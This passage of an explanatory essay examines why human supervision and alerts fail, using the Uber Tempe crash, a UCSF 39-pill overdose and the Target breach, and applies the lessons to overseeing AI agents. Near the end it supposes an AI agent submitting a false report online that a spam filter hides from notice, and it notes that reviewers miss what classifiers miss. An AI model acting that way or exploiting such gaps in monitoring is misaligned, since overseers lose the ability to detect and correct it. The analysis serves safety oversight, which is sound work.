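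Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person and installed a tablet that made recording easier. This allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the remaining operator's workload and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

The agency determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

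After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that chimes and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in that seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The operator had looked away for at least three seconds seven times in the last three minutes, so such a system would probably have intervened before the car reached the woman.

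### Thirty-nine pills in San Francisco

In 2013, staff at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills instead of one, as UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) confirms. Unlike the operator in Tempe, they received explicit warnings in time to act on them. The most detailed account is by Robert Wachter, a professor at the hospital who interviewed staff for a book, so it is less independent than a safety board's report.

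The error began when the doctor entered the dose without realising that the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. The software therefore multiplied a normal dose by the boy's weight and produced an order for 38½ pills.

The doctor clicked past an alert that the order was an overdose. The pharmacist who received the order also dismissed an alert, according to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* A robot then dispensed the pills. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, reports Wachter's point that a person counting out so many pills might have questioned the order.

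The nurse thought 39 pills seemed a lot and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode instead, and the computer confirmed the dose. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

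### Why the serious alert looked like the others

Wachter counted about 30,000 pop-up alerts a month shown to doctors by the hospital's software, and about 160,000 shown to pharmacists. An extract from his book in O'Reilly's *The Doctor* says the doctor in this case got an alert even when she ordered Tylenol, a common painkiller, every four hours for a child with a fever. She was also busy with other sick children. In a passage quoted by EyeWorld, Wachter writes that she took the overdose warning for "yet another annoying one with no clinical significance".

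Her assumption was reasonable for most of the alerts she saw, but it was disastrous in this case. When the same kind of pop-up warns of both a trivial excess and a 39-fold overdose, a doctor has to read each one closely to tell them apart.

Wachter recommends removing alerts that people always dismiss, because each needless one makes them less likely to notice the next important one. This would help with the Tylenol warnings, but applying it to whole categories could make things worse. If doctors dismissed nearly every overdose alert because most concerned small excesses, a hospital might remove the entire category, including the warning about the 39 pills. Grading alerts by the size of the overdose would avoid this. The software could show no alert for small excesses and block orders for more than, say, ten times the usual dose until someone called a senior pharmacist. Very few legitimate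 orders would be that large, so this block could have the high precision that a blocking alert needs.

Alert fatigue explains the first two dismissals better than it explains the nurse's decision. She noticed the problem without any alert, then deferred to the computer, which is automation bias. The barcode scan could show only that the pills matched the order, but she took it as an independent check of the order itself.

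The pharmacist was in a similar position, because the order arrived with a doctor's signature. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, attributes the decision to keep the dose at each step to people's trust in the record system. If three people each independently missed one such error in ten, all three would miss one such error in a thousand. In this hospital, each person had reason to think that someone else had already checked the dose, so the protection was much weaker. A company that has an engineer approve whatever a classifier has passed faces the same problem. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that auto mode had missed.

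### The Target data breach

Later in 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with other personal information about up to 70 million people. The main official account is *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee. Its account of the alerts relies largely on a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation.

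Target had installed malware-detection software from the security company FireEye. On 30 November, the attackers installed a program for moving stolen card data out of Target's network, and FireEye's software raised an alert. On 2 December, they installed updated versions, which set off more alerts, and began sending the data out. Target's antivirus software had also flagged suspicious activity on the same server around 28 November. But Target didn't confirm the breach until after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. It removed most of the malware on 15 December.

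Responding to the first alert within two days could therefore have stopped the card data from leaving Target's network. FireEye's software could also have deleted the malicious programs automatically, but Businessweek reported that Target's security team had switched this function off. Security teams often prefer to decide themselves what to delete, because automatic deletion can break legitimate software. With the function off, a malicious program keeps running if the team fails to act, as happened at Target.

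People often cite the Target breach as an example of alert fatigue, though the public evidence doesn't establish that. Target said in 2014 that its staff had evaluated some of the attackers' activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. It also mentioned the vast number of events its systems record each week. Fewer alerts would help if analysts had stopped reading them, but if they read the alerts about the attack and misjudged them, they might have needed more information about what the program did. According to Businessweek's source, FireEye's software had given those alerts its highest severity grade, so grading alone was not enough.

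### Harm that nobody outside notices

Target learned of its breach from an outside agency, but an AI agent's mistake may go unnoticed. Suppose an agent with live internet access submits a false report through a public website, and the website marks it as spam. Filtering the report limits the harm, but it also makes the mistake less likely to be discovered, because someone who had wasted a day on the report might have complained.

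The company running the agent would then learn of the action only by examining its own records, and Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings of its operators. Cutting off live internet access would prevent such actions during tests without relying on anyone to notice them, but it would not speed up detection elsewhere.

### What one accident can establish

A single well-documented accident is enough to prove that a type of failure can happen. The Tempe crash showed that engineers can't assume a trained operator will take over whenever the software can't brake hard enough. It also showed that a measure against false alarms depended on an operator whom nobody was checking, a problem that a test of the software alone could have missed.

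Accident reports can also show how causes interact. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the Tempe crash, and Volvo's braking system prevented it in most of the simulations. A second employee or an earlier alert might also have prevented it. Each of these remedies could receive full credit for preventing the same death, so investigators can't sensibly divide the responsibility into percentages or add up the remedies' benefits.

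Accident reports can't show how often supervision fails, because people seldom investigate alerts that worked. The UK AI Security Institute's incident report includes a rare exception, in which a human reviewer stopped an AI agent's harmful contribution to a software project. Most successes of this kind leave little record beyond a refused request.

Crash records distort the evidence on human supervision because they omit interventions that prevent a crash entirely. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In one of them, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a much worse collision, but the event was listed only because of the parked car. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and a list of crashes can't show how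 many times an operator stepped in successfully.

A larger collection of accidents has the same weakness. The Boston Globe found more than 200 deaths linked to unheeded alarms on patient monitors in American hospitals between 2005 and 2010, according to EyeWorld. This is strong evidence of a serious problem, but the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied raised millions of alarms in a month at one hospital, and nobody knows how many deaths such alarms prevent. The count may also be too low, since a hospital may never connect a death with a silenced alarm.

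Investigators also start out knowing which alert mattered. The San Francisco doctor saw the overdose warning in a month when the hospital's software produced roughly 190,000 others for doctors and pharmacists, and the alert Target's analysts received did not indicate that it would lead to the loss of 40 million card numbers. To judge whether they were careless, an investigator would need to know how they handled similar alerts that turned out to be harmless.

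The missing figures are sometimes easy to collect. Uber's 18 phone violations are a minimum, because supervisors usually looked at recordings only after a complaint. Before anyone was hurt, the company could have estimated how often its operators looked away from the road by watching a random sample of the recordings.
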